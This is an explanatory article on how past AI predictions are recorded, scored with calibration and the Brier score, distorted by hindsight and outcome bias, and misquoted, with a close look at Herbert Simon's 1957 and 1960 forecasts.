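# The history of AI forecasts: how predictions are kept, lost and judged in hindsight

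## What makes a forecast checkable, and how it is scored

People have published dated predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Some are about a single feat, such as a computer winning the world chess championship. Others are about when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can. Readers mostly go back to old predictions to judge new ones. Today's promises deserve less trust if the field has always promised too much, but if its progress has always come as a surprise, perhaps it is today's doubts that deserve less trust.

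People still make both arguments. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He cited the fact that several companies' models performed about equally well and none had a clear lead. A year later, the writer Benjamin Todd argued in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most forecasters had made the opposite mistake, expecting slower progress than the previous 18 months brought. Other people grade one person's predictions to decide how far to trust that person. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the blogger danluu did this for Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, checking his claims that technology companies were dying against their revenues.

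When people reason from the record like this, errors in it carry over into their judgements today. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for policymakers from the research organisation RAND, repeats a finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. Grace had pointed this out ten years earlier in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and the two researchers who made the mistake agreed.

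### The parts of a forecast record

A forecast record is a prediction kept in its original wording, with its author, date and context. Grading it also requires a probability (or a range, for a year or quantity) and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true.

Take an invented sentence, "AI will soon match doctors", and suppose that somebody finds it today in a pile of old clippings.

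A grader can't judge a prediction that something will happen "soon" without knowing when it was made. If it was made in 1970, it has presumably failed, but if it was made last year, it is still open. The grader also needs a deadline, and has to wait until then to mark the prediction wrong, although it can come true earlier.

Without the exact wording, readers can't tell whether the clipping is a reporter's paraphrase of a much weaker claim, such as "AI could soon match doctors at reading X-rays". Without an author, they can't credit or fault anyone for the prediction, or compare it with the same person's other predictions. Context matters because the speaker may have been answering a question about what would happen if hospitals pooled all their patient files, or summarizing a view in order to attack it.

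The resolution criteria are usually the hardest part to supply afterwards. A forecast that AI will match doctors needs to specify the task, such as diagnosis from a written case, surgery or telling a family bad news. It also needs to specify whether "doctors" means the average family doctor or the best specialist in the country. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) repeatedly ran into this problem when he tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. A forecast from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. One from 1964 expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. Nobody can tell, because the forecaster left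 no rule for deciding.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the right data are missing. A 1967 forecast predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started counting at 15. Good criteria therefore also name the source that will be used to grade the forecast.

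A checkable forecast also needs a stated probability. "AI will soon match doctors" sounds certain, but the speaker may have meant "more likely than not". Muehlhauser points out that if half of a large set of predictions come true, that is a good result for someone who was 50 per cent sure of each and a poor one for someone who was 90 per cent sure. Words like "likely" are too imprecise to replace a number. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite an experiment in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. They also expect forecasters to remember a phrase such as "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

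Lehner and colleagues tried to score vague forecasts. They took 237 predicted events from 14 published documents on international politics and asked readers to estimate the probability that the document implied for each event. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened. The resulting scores depend in good part on the readers and judges. Across all the events, one reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62. When two judges both gave a definite verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79 per cent of the time.

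David Sacks declared the "doomer" forecast wrong in a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). As he summarized the forecast, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly reach "a godlike superintelligence". He named no forecaster and gave no year or probability in that summary, which makes the forecast hard to check. Someone who expected all this in 2028 had not been proved wrong by August 2025, though the existence of several evenly matched models may well have been evidence against them.

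A stranger could grade the invented sentence if it were rewritten as something like this: on 1 March 2024 a named radiologist, asked about hospitals in rich countries, gave a 30 per cent probability that by the end of 2028 a published trial would find an AI system at least as accurate as the median of 50 practising doctors, all diagnosing the same patients from the same files. This version is duller and narrower. People who write forecasting documents complained to Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity keep them from saying what they mean. They have a point, because a trial could come out in the AI's favour while patients still needed doctors for nearly everything. But the broad sentence leaves the choice of test to whoever grades it, and that person already knows what happened.

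### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose the record is complete. A forecaster gave an event 10 per cent, and it happened. Was the forecast bad?

If an event that was given a 10 per cent chance happens, that alone cannot show whether the forecast was good, because events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. It still provides some evidence about other forecasts. A rival who said 40 per cent gave the event four times the probability, and so looks somewhat better, but chance can easily produce a gap like that.

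Given enough forecasts, a grader can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. To measure this, the grader groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early table of this kind, covering 85 forecasts of rain, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained 7 per cent of the time when the stated chance was below 20 per cent, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter days from drier ones, but gave probabilities that were too high.

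Judging calibration requires many forecasts from the same source. If one person's probabilities run too high and another's too low, the two sets together can look well calibrated when neither is. A small sample can also mislead. If ten unrelated events each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, three or more of them will still happen about 7 per cent of the time. Events in AI are often related, and one breakthrough can make several predictions come true in the same month, so ten forecasts may provide only as much information as two or three unrelated ones.

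Sarma and colleagues note that human-level AI has not arrived yet, so no forecast of its date can be shown to have been accurate. They add that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short-term, sharply defined questions may be badly calibrated on distant, vague ones.

Brier's paper also contains the score that now carries his name. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters today usually write it like this:

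Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. The score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, treats that score as the mark of an uninformed forecast. Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double these and run from 0 to 2. Some writers still use his scale, so it's worth checking which one a published score is on.

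Why square the gap? Brier was worried about forecasters who play the system by writing down whatever scores well instead of what they believe. Squaring removes the incentive. If an event's real chance is p and the forecaster says f, the score to expect works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the (f − p)² term, which reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p, so the best policy is to state the probability one actually believes. A forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself".

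The remaining part, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the events still are to the forecaster, so good calibration does not guarantee a good score. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the research group AI Impacts compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One says 80 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time; the other says 93 per cent and is right 93 per cent of the time. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first scores 0.16 and the second about 0.07. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Muehlhauser gives the example of a person who assigns 50 per cent to heads on every toss of a fair coin, and whose forecasts are very well calibrated but useless.

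A low score can also reflect easy questions rather than skill. Muehlhauser warns that people who forecast sport or the weather may get better scores than people who forecast rare disasters, even if they are no better at forecasting. Comparing scores is fair only when forecasters answer the same questions, so Karger and colleagues make every AI system in their test answer the full set, which prevents any system from skipping the hard ones.

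### What memory does to a score

All of this assumes that f is the number the forecaster gave at the time. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10 per cent chance, and three of them happen. Later, with no written record, the forecaster recalls having said 40 per cent for those three and 5 per cent for the other seven.

| | Three events that happened | Seven that did not | Brier score |
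|---|---|---|---|
| Stated at the time | 10% each: 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 | 10% each: 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 2.50 / 10 = 0.25 |
| Remembered later | 40% each: 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 | 5% each: 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175 | 1.0975 / 10 ≈ 0.11 |

The real score, 0.25, is no better than the score for saying 50 per cent ten times. A flat 30 per cent for everything would have scored better, at 0.21. The remembered score makes the forecaster look skilled. For comparison, the ten actual rain forecasts in Brier's paper, with rain on three of the ten occasions, score just under 0.10 on the same scale.

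A forecaster may misremember an old forecast honestly. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth found that students who had put probabilities on the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow later tended to recall higher figures than they had given for the things they believed had happened. Even a careful grader can't catch this error without a record made at the time, because the sums in the lower row are correct.

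### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and selection effects

That shift in memory is one form of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. It can affect graders as easily as forecasters. A grader who knows that an event happened may think a 10 per cent forecast was foolish, even though most informed people would have said the same at the time.

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision or an argument by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling subjects that 8 per cent of patients died from a certain heart operation. The subjects still rated a physician's decision to operate lower when the patient died than when he lived. The original experiment had 20 subjects, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision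 Quality*, found the same effect with 692. Readers can judge arguments about AI in the same way, for example by dismissing sound reasoning that gave an event a 10 per cent chance because the event then happened.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by which predictions people made, kept or chose to grade. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few hand-picked cases, with writers choosing prescient or embarrassing forecasts depending on whether they think such forecasting can be done. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, selects failures by design. It sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", with no category for predictions that came true, so every settled prediction in it would be a failure even if most AI forecasts had been right.

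## The experiments on hindsight bias

Psychologists have studied hindsight bias in the laboratory for about fifty years. Baruch Fischhoff began this work as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His first experiments used past events that his subjects knew nothing about, because people who don't know how an old war ended are as unsure of its outcome as they would be of a future war's.

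### The Gurkha war

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some facts in it favoured the British and others favoured the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely, in mountains that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war in the plains, and all but one of the British commanders suffered minor defeats. The passage stopped before the war ended. The students then gave each of four possible outcomes a probability, with the total adding up to 100 per cent: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

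A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true. The British won, so three of the four After groups read a false ending. Every group estimated how probable each outcome was, based on the passage. The false endings let Fischhoff separate the effect of learning an outcome from the effect of learning the truth. If he had used only the real ending, a critic could have said that it helped students notice what the passage already implied.

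The Before group gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while the group that read of a British victory gave it 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent in the Before group.

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two patients in psychotherapy, and he ran two of the four events with two separate sets of students. That made six small experiments with four endings each, or 24 comparisons. In all 24, the After group rated the ending it had read as more likely than the Before group did, a shift Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The British victory had the largest rise, 23.4 points, so it overstates the usual size of the effect. Only 2.1 per cent of the After subjects gave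 a probability of 100 per cent to the ending they had read.

The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale for its importance to the outcome. Those who read of a British victory gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", presumably because the officers had learned caution in time. Those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11, and those who read no ending gave it 4.28. Someone who rereads an old debate about AI may likewise give more weight to the argument that turned out to be right.

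### Trying to ignore the ending

A grader of old forecasts knows the outcome and has to set it aside. Fischhoff's next two experiments tested whether people can do this. In the second, 80 students read the passages with endings and tried to answer as they would have without knowing the endings. In the third, students read an ending and then guessed how students elsewhere, who had not read one, had answered.

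The table gives the results for the Gurkha war. The first figure in each cell is the average from students who read no ending, and the second is from students who read that this outcome had happened.

| Outcome | Own judgement | "As if you did not know" | What other students answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 → 57.2 | 29.4 → 29.8 | 26.4 → 39.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 → 38.4 | 23.5 → 21.7 | 24.5 → 42.6 |
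| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 → 48.0 | 34.7 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 26.6 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 → 27.0 | 12.4 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 26.2 |

Over all four events, students who tried to ignore the ending still rated it higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. The effect was weak for the Gurkha war, where three of the four figures in the middle column hardly rise or even fall. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error, which is plausible with between 15 and 20 students in each group. In the third experiment, ratings of the reported ending rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. So instructions to disregard the outcome removed, at best, a small part of its effect.

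The students also assumed that facts they found important after learning the outcome would have seemed important beforehand. Those who tried to ignore being told of a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway, and students in the third experiment believed that others had seen the same patterns. The same mistake can lead a grader to think that a forecaster in 1990 or 2015 overlooked something obvious.

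Fischhoff's favoured explanation was that as soon as people hear an outcome, they fit it into everything else they know about the event, so easily that they don't notice doing it. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming in from the entrance could have got lost.

### Remembered forecasts

Fischhoff himself raised a weakness in these experiments. Nobody knows the correct probability of a British victory given those 150 words, so 57.2 per cent can't be proved worse than 33.8. Learning an outcome can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance of blue on the fifth draw then seems to be 50 per cent. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable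 to think that the chance had been slightly higher. A person who initially thought every proportion equally likely should now put that chance at 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

In their study of President Nixon's 1972 trips, they therefore asked people to recall numbers they had written down, because those answers could be checked. Before a trip, students in Israel filled in a form listing 15 possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trip, the researchers asked the same students, without advance warning, to fill in the form again with the same numbers. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given at the time. The researchers shuffled the items so that nobody could simply recall a run of answers. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had happened, and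 the researchers used those beliefs instead of the facts in their analysis.

About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher numbers than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 84 per cent when three to six months separated the two forms, and 67 per cent when the gap was two weeks. The effect was much weaker for events that had not happened: 57 per cent of the students tended to remember lower numbers than they had given, little more than would be expected by chance. According to a line fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event 20 per cent remembered about 61 per cent if they believed it had happened, and about 20 per cent otherwise. The 61 per cent figure is uncertain because few unlikely events happened, and some points on the graph rest on five answers or fewer. Only about half of the original students were in class for the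 second form, though the researchers reached some of the others by post.

Misremembering forecasts in this way makes a forecaster's past look less surprising than it was. The students believed that 10 per cent of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16 per cent of those they had given a 5 per cent chance. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth thought that this would stop people from learning. A forecaster who gave an event a 30 per cent chance, but remembers giving it 50, may resolve to take 50 per cent risks more seriously and so be unprepared for the next event that seems to have a 30 per cent chance.

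Having made a forecast did not reduce the students' bias either. Other students, who had made no forecast before the trips, tried afterwards to say what they would have predicted, and they showed about the same bias.

### Two designs and three levels

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, distinguishes two designs for these experiments. In the memory design, each person gives an estimate before the outcome and tries to reproduce it afterwards, as in the Nixon study. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome but answers as if it had not, while another group is not told, as in Fischhoff's second experiment. The memory design has the advantage that each person's answer can be checked against their original estimate, but the hypothetical design is closer to the position of somebody grading another person's forecast.

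Roese and Vohs also divide hindsight bias into three levels. Suppose a researcher in 2021 gave a 20 per cent chance that an AI system would pass a certain exam by 2025, and one did. Memory distortion would be recalling that she had said 50 per cent. Inevitability would be believing that it had to happen, with so much money going into the field. Foreseeability would be believing that she could see it coming. A written record of her forecast can settle what she said. It also provides some evidence about whether she could see the pass coming, since she thought it unlikely, but it can't show whether the pass had to happen.

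The levels of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions, even in the same people. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, played recordings of 16 everyday situations to 46 younger and 45 older adults in Germany. The listeners rated on scales from 0 to 100 how they expected each situation to turn out, how well they could foresee the outcome and how far it was already determined. After hearing the endings, they recalled their expectations and rated foreseeability and inevitability again. Their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the actual ending, which is ordinary hindsight bias. But they rated the outcomes 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before.

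Groß and Bayen think that the listeners had trouble explaining the endings because the recordings gave no reasons for them. This fits the research that Roese and Vohs review, which found that an outcome seems more inevitable when a better story leads up to it. Surprising outcomes can also increase the bias, but only when people find an explanation that removes the surprise. If this is right, a grader may be more prone to hindsight bias after reading several good explanations of why an AI method succeeded than on the day of the announcement.

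### How large the effect is, and how general

Psychologists often state the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.4 and the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

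In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments. They used 890 people to repeat the second experiment from Fischhoff's 1975 paper, in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. They used 608 people to repeat an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), in which people judge how likely the results of scientific studies were, and found a *d* of 0.40.

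A team in Brazil got a different result when they repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people, after registering their plan in advance. In another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) report no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons, *d* was 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is so lopsided that one of the figures may be a misprint. A database of replications lists one more failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its subject is so close to that of the Brazilian study that the two may belong to a single project.

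The Brazilian result is hard to dismiss because the study had 431 participants, several times as many as Fischhoff had in the same experiment. The study by Chen and colleagues was even larger and found a clear effect. Both teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, so neither study directly tests the 24 out of 24 result from his first.

Older reviews that pooled many studies suggest that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Of the 95 studies, 83 had been published. If researchers were less likely to publish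 experiments that found no effect, the true average is lower.

Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, than for real events and case histories, which AI forecasts resemble more. They found smaller effects for outcomes that were good or bad for someone than for neutral ones, and many outcomes in AI please one side of an argument and embarrass the other.

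In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that later studies had found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, from medical diagnosis to the evaluation of patents. He founded the field and writes that he chose studies he especially likes, so his article is better evidence of how widely the bias occurs than of how often researchers look for it and don't find it. Taken together, the results support a real effect of moderate average size that varies a good deal with the material and the people. They don't justify assuming that every grader has the bias, or subtracting a fixed number of points from every remembered forecast.

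The experiments described here used wars, riots, patients, state visits, laboratory results and everyday situations, but none used forecasts about AI. Applying their results to AI forecasts assumes that people judge these forecasts much as they judge other uncertain events. That seems reasonable, but the effect could well be larger or smaller.

### When it is rational to revise an estimate

The urn example shows that some hindsight is justified, and two philosophers have argued that much of it is. Kevin Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* starts with a guess about someone else's belief. A stranger might guess that Dorst's brother is 60 per cent confident that Dorst likes broccoli. If Dorst then reveals that he does, the stranger should raise the guess, because the brother probably knows.

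Dorst says that people are in a similar position towards their own opinions. A person who says "75 per cent" about an election is rarely sure that 75 captures exactly how confident she is. Call her real confidence X. She can only estimate it, and her estimate is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This average is E(X), and E(X | e) is the same average after she learns that the event e has happened. The definition of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, gives

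Cov(X, e) = P(e) × [E(X | e) − E(X)]

where e counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. P(e) is positive, so her estimate of X should go up exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that she expects to have been more confident of things that happen than of things that don't. Anyone who trusts her own judgement at all expects that.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster thinks her original confidence in an event was either 40 or 80 per cent, with equal chances. Her estimate of that confidence is 60 per cent. If the event happens, she should put two-to-one odds on 80, because the event was twice as likely if her confidence was 80 as if it was 40. Her estimate should then rise to about 67. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 50.

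Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), makes a related case about judging other people, for two reasons. First, a grader rarely has all the evidence the other person had. A long-serving railway employee knows things about a stretch of track that no jury briefing contains. If a train then derails there, that is some evidence that what the employee knew pointed to danger. Second, even a grader who has all the evidence can be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten the formula for working out the risk. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9 per cent chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 per cent. If an exposed person gets the cancer, the first version is probably right.

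Dorst and Hedden both say that they are not defending shifts of every size, but we can roughly calculate how much of Fischhoff's effect their argument could excuse. If a reader's possible interpretations of a passage are well calibrated, the justified rise equals the variance of the probabilities they imply divided by the average of those probabilities. Fischhoff's four outcomes started at 25 per cent on average. A rise of 10.8 points from there is justified for a reader who thinks the right figure could easily be 16 points higher or lower. That much uncertainty is not absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The rise for a British victory would require an uncertainty of about 28 points, which is harder to believe. The false endings don't affect the calculation, since the students had no reason to doubt them.

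The bias in the Nixon study is much harder to excuse. The students had to reproduce a number they had written down, whatever their real confidence had been. A student who has forgotten the number may sensibly use the outcome as a clue. But if she judges the accuracy of her forecasts correctly, her guesses for the events that happened should match the numbers she gave on average, with errors in both directions. Most students guessed too high more often than too low.

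Dorst accepts that his argument fails when people know exactly what their earlier judgement was, and a reader of his post objected that they usually do. The objection holds for a forecast recorded as a number, because a grader who can read that number learns nothing more about it from the outcome.

The argument is stronger as a defence of judgements about somebody else's knowledge. In *Finding Error*, a paper on the law of evidence, Sanchirico (2003) separates the two cases and argues that using an outcome to assess another person's estimate can be rational. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues similarly that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. If an employee of an AI company gave a 90 per cent chance to an event that outsiders thought unlikely, and it happened, outsiders may reasonably suspect that she knew something they did not. One event is weak evidence for this, though,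 and a long run of forecasts would be much better.

Roese and Vohs think hindsight is proper for decisions about the present and the future, but risks error when people use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier. In their example, a second doctor sees an obvious tumour on a later X-ray and testifies that the first doctor should have seen it on an earlier one, which looks normal to the unaided eye. Hedden, by contrast, would count the tumour a little against the first doctor. Neither view justifies raising a forecaster's stated probability after the event. Doing so would also count the outcome twice, because the Brier score already includes it.

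### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. *I knew it all along*, a later study of the bias, describes an experiment Fischhoff published in 1977, in which subjects who had learned about the bias and tried to avoid it still showed it. His 2025 review concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Aiyer and colleagues found a similar problem with the related outcome bias, where people who sincerely believed that outcomes shouldn't count still rated decisions by how they had turned out.

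Another remedy is to think of reasons why things might have gone differently. Roese and Vohs conclude that this can reduce the bias, which fits their account of the cause, since a second explanation competes with the one that made the outcome look inevitable. But when Guilbault and colleagues pooled the studies that had tried to reduce the bias by any method, the effects were no smaller than in other studies. Pooling could still hide one good method among several useless ones. Hedden worries that if some hindsight is rational, pushing people away from it may make their judgements worse.

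A small experiment in Heidelberg suggests that removing the outcome from view can reduce hindsight bias, even in people who read it only moments before. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) explained the bias to 90 people and gave them short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. People who saw the actual outcome on the page, and tried to answer as if they hadn't, gave it an average probability of 58.9 per cent, against 49.8 per cent from people who did not know it. The researchers then showed the first group the same scenario without the outcome and asked them not to use what they had read. Their average fell to 49.2 per cent.

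So people may be able to set an outcome aside when they no longer see it during the task. Salmen and colleagues suspect that part of the usual effect comes from how experimenters ask the question. If the outcome is printed next to the question, people may take this as a hint that it matters. The bias in some experiments would then be partly a matter of communication, and easier to reduce. A grader could borrow the method by using documents of the time to estimate what was reasonable to expect, working on a page that doesn't mention what happened, before looking up the forecaster's number.

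The order of the answers still mattered two weeks later, when 64 of the 90 people answered again without the outcome on the page. Those whose last answer to a scenario had been the unbiased kind gave the true outcome 54.2 per cent, and those whose last answer had been made with the outcome in view gave it 63.2 per cent. The researchers also asked how well people remembered their earlier answers. People gave the true outcome about 43 per cent for scenarios they had never seen, about 54 per cent for scenarios they only recognised, and about 68 per cent where they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. The bias was largest where people were most confident in their memories, though that group contains only 36 answers.

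## What AI's founders predicted, and how they were quoted

People who argue that AI researchers always promise too much often start with the bold predictions the field's founders made in the 1950s and 1960s. Most readers know these predictions as single sentences copied from one article to the next. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to know whether the record was a reason to discount new forecasts. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions.

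### Simon's talk of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or statements about such programs.

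These forecasts are better than most from the period because each has an author, a date and a deadline. None gives a probability, and only the chess prediction comes close to having a rule for grading it.

Simon also told his audience what he based his predictions on. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include his list of existing programs. One found proofs of theorems, another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few".

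The chess prediction failed. According to AGIRecord, an online ledger of AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years after Simon's deadline. A few months later, Sullivan (1997) pointed out in a mailing list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that the match was not for an official title, but most people considered Kasparov the best human player.

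The ledger, a list of failed predictions about human-level AI, includes the chess prediction and leaves out the other three. A chess champion is not human-level AI, but the two seemed closer in 1957. According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, some of the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue did what Simon had said a computer would do, but without the general intelligence those researchers expected to come with it.

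In 1997, the closest match Sullivan could think of for the predicted theorem was a proof found the year before by a program at Argonne National Laboratory. It settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the mathematician Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s. The program therefore proved the theorem but did not discover it. AI systems have since proved important theorems with far less human help, so the only remaining dispute is how late the prediction was.

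The music prediction is much harder to grade because Simon didn't specify which critics would have to accept the music, or how many. In the same talk, he described a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and said that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. A generous grader could call the prediction nearly true when he made it. But 40 years later, Sullivan had no candidate and asked other readers for one.

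Sullivan couldn't settle the psychology prediction either, though he thought computer models of thought had become influential. In the wording he copied from a lecturer's teaching notes, most psychological theories would take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The version in Conversable Economist ends after "qualitative statements", so it would come true if psychologists mostly stated their theories in words, which many of them were already doing in 1957.

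Simon's broadest claim in the talk was that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no deadline, so no grader can say in which year the claim should have come true. Muehlhauser thinks "visible future" sounds like a matter of decades, given the ten-year predictions around it, but he calls its meaning unclear. Conversable Economist wrote in 2020 that we were still a considerable distance from machines with that range.

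Hans Berliner, a chess player who went on to write chess programs, later recalled laughing at Simon's prediction because the program behind it had never played a tournament game and he saw nothing in it that could reach master level. His recollection appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. His reasons were good and he may well have laughed, but he was writing after Deep Blue's victory, and he remembered the talk as Simon's 1956 inaugural address as president of the society, while the published version describes a 1957 banquet address.

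Berliner also reported that, in later years, Simon defended the prediction by saying that such predictions were important because they galvanised a field towards its goals. If that was his purpose in 1957, he may have been setting a target as much as estimating a date. But this defence is second-hand and dates from after the deadline. In the talk itself, Simon said he based the predictions on recent developments and the speed of research.

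### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser lists this among the most commonly quoted early forecasts, but argues that in context it is less clear that Simon meant human-level AI.

The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 1,000 invoices or dig 12 metres of trench, while a person can process 10 invoices or dig 10 metres. The machine is better at both. But an hour of digging means 1,000 fewer invoices processed if the machine does it and only 10 fewer if the person does, so a firm with a limited number of machines will put them on the invoices and send the person to dig.

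Simon concluded that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving with no set procedure, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations. Quoting the line as a prediction that human work would end by 1980 therefore misrepresents him.

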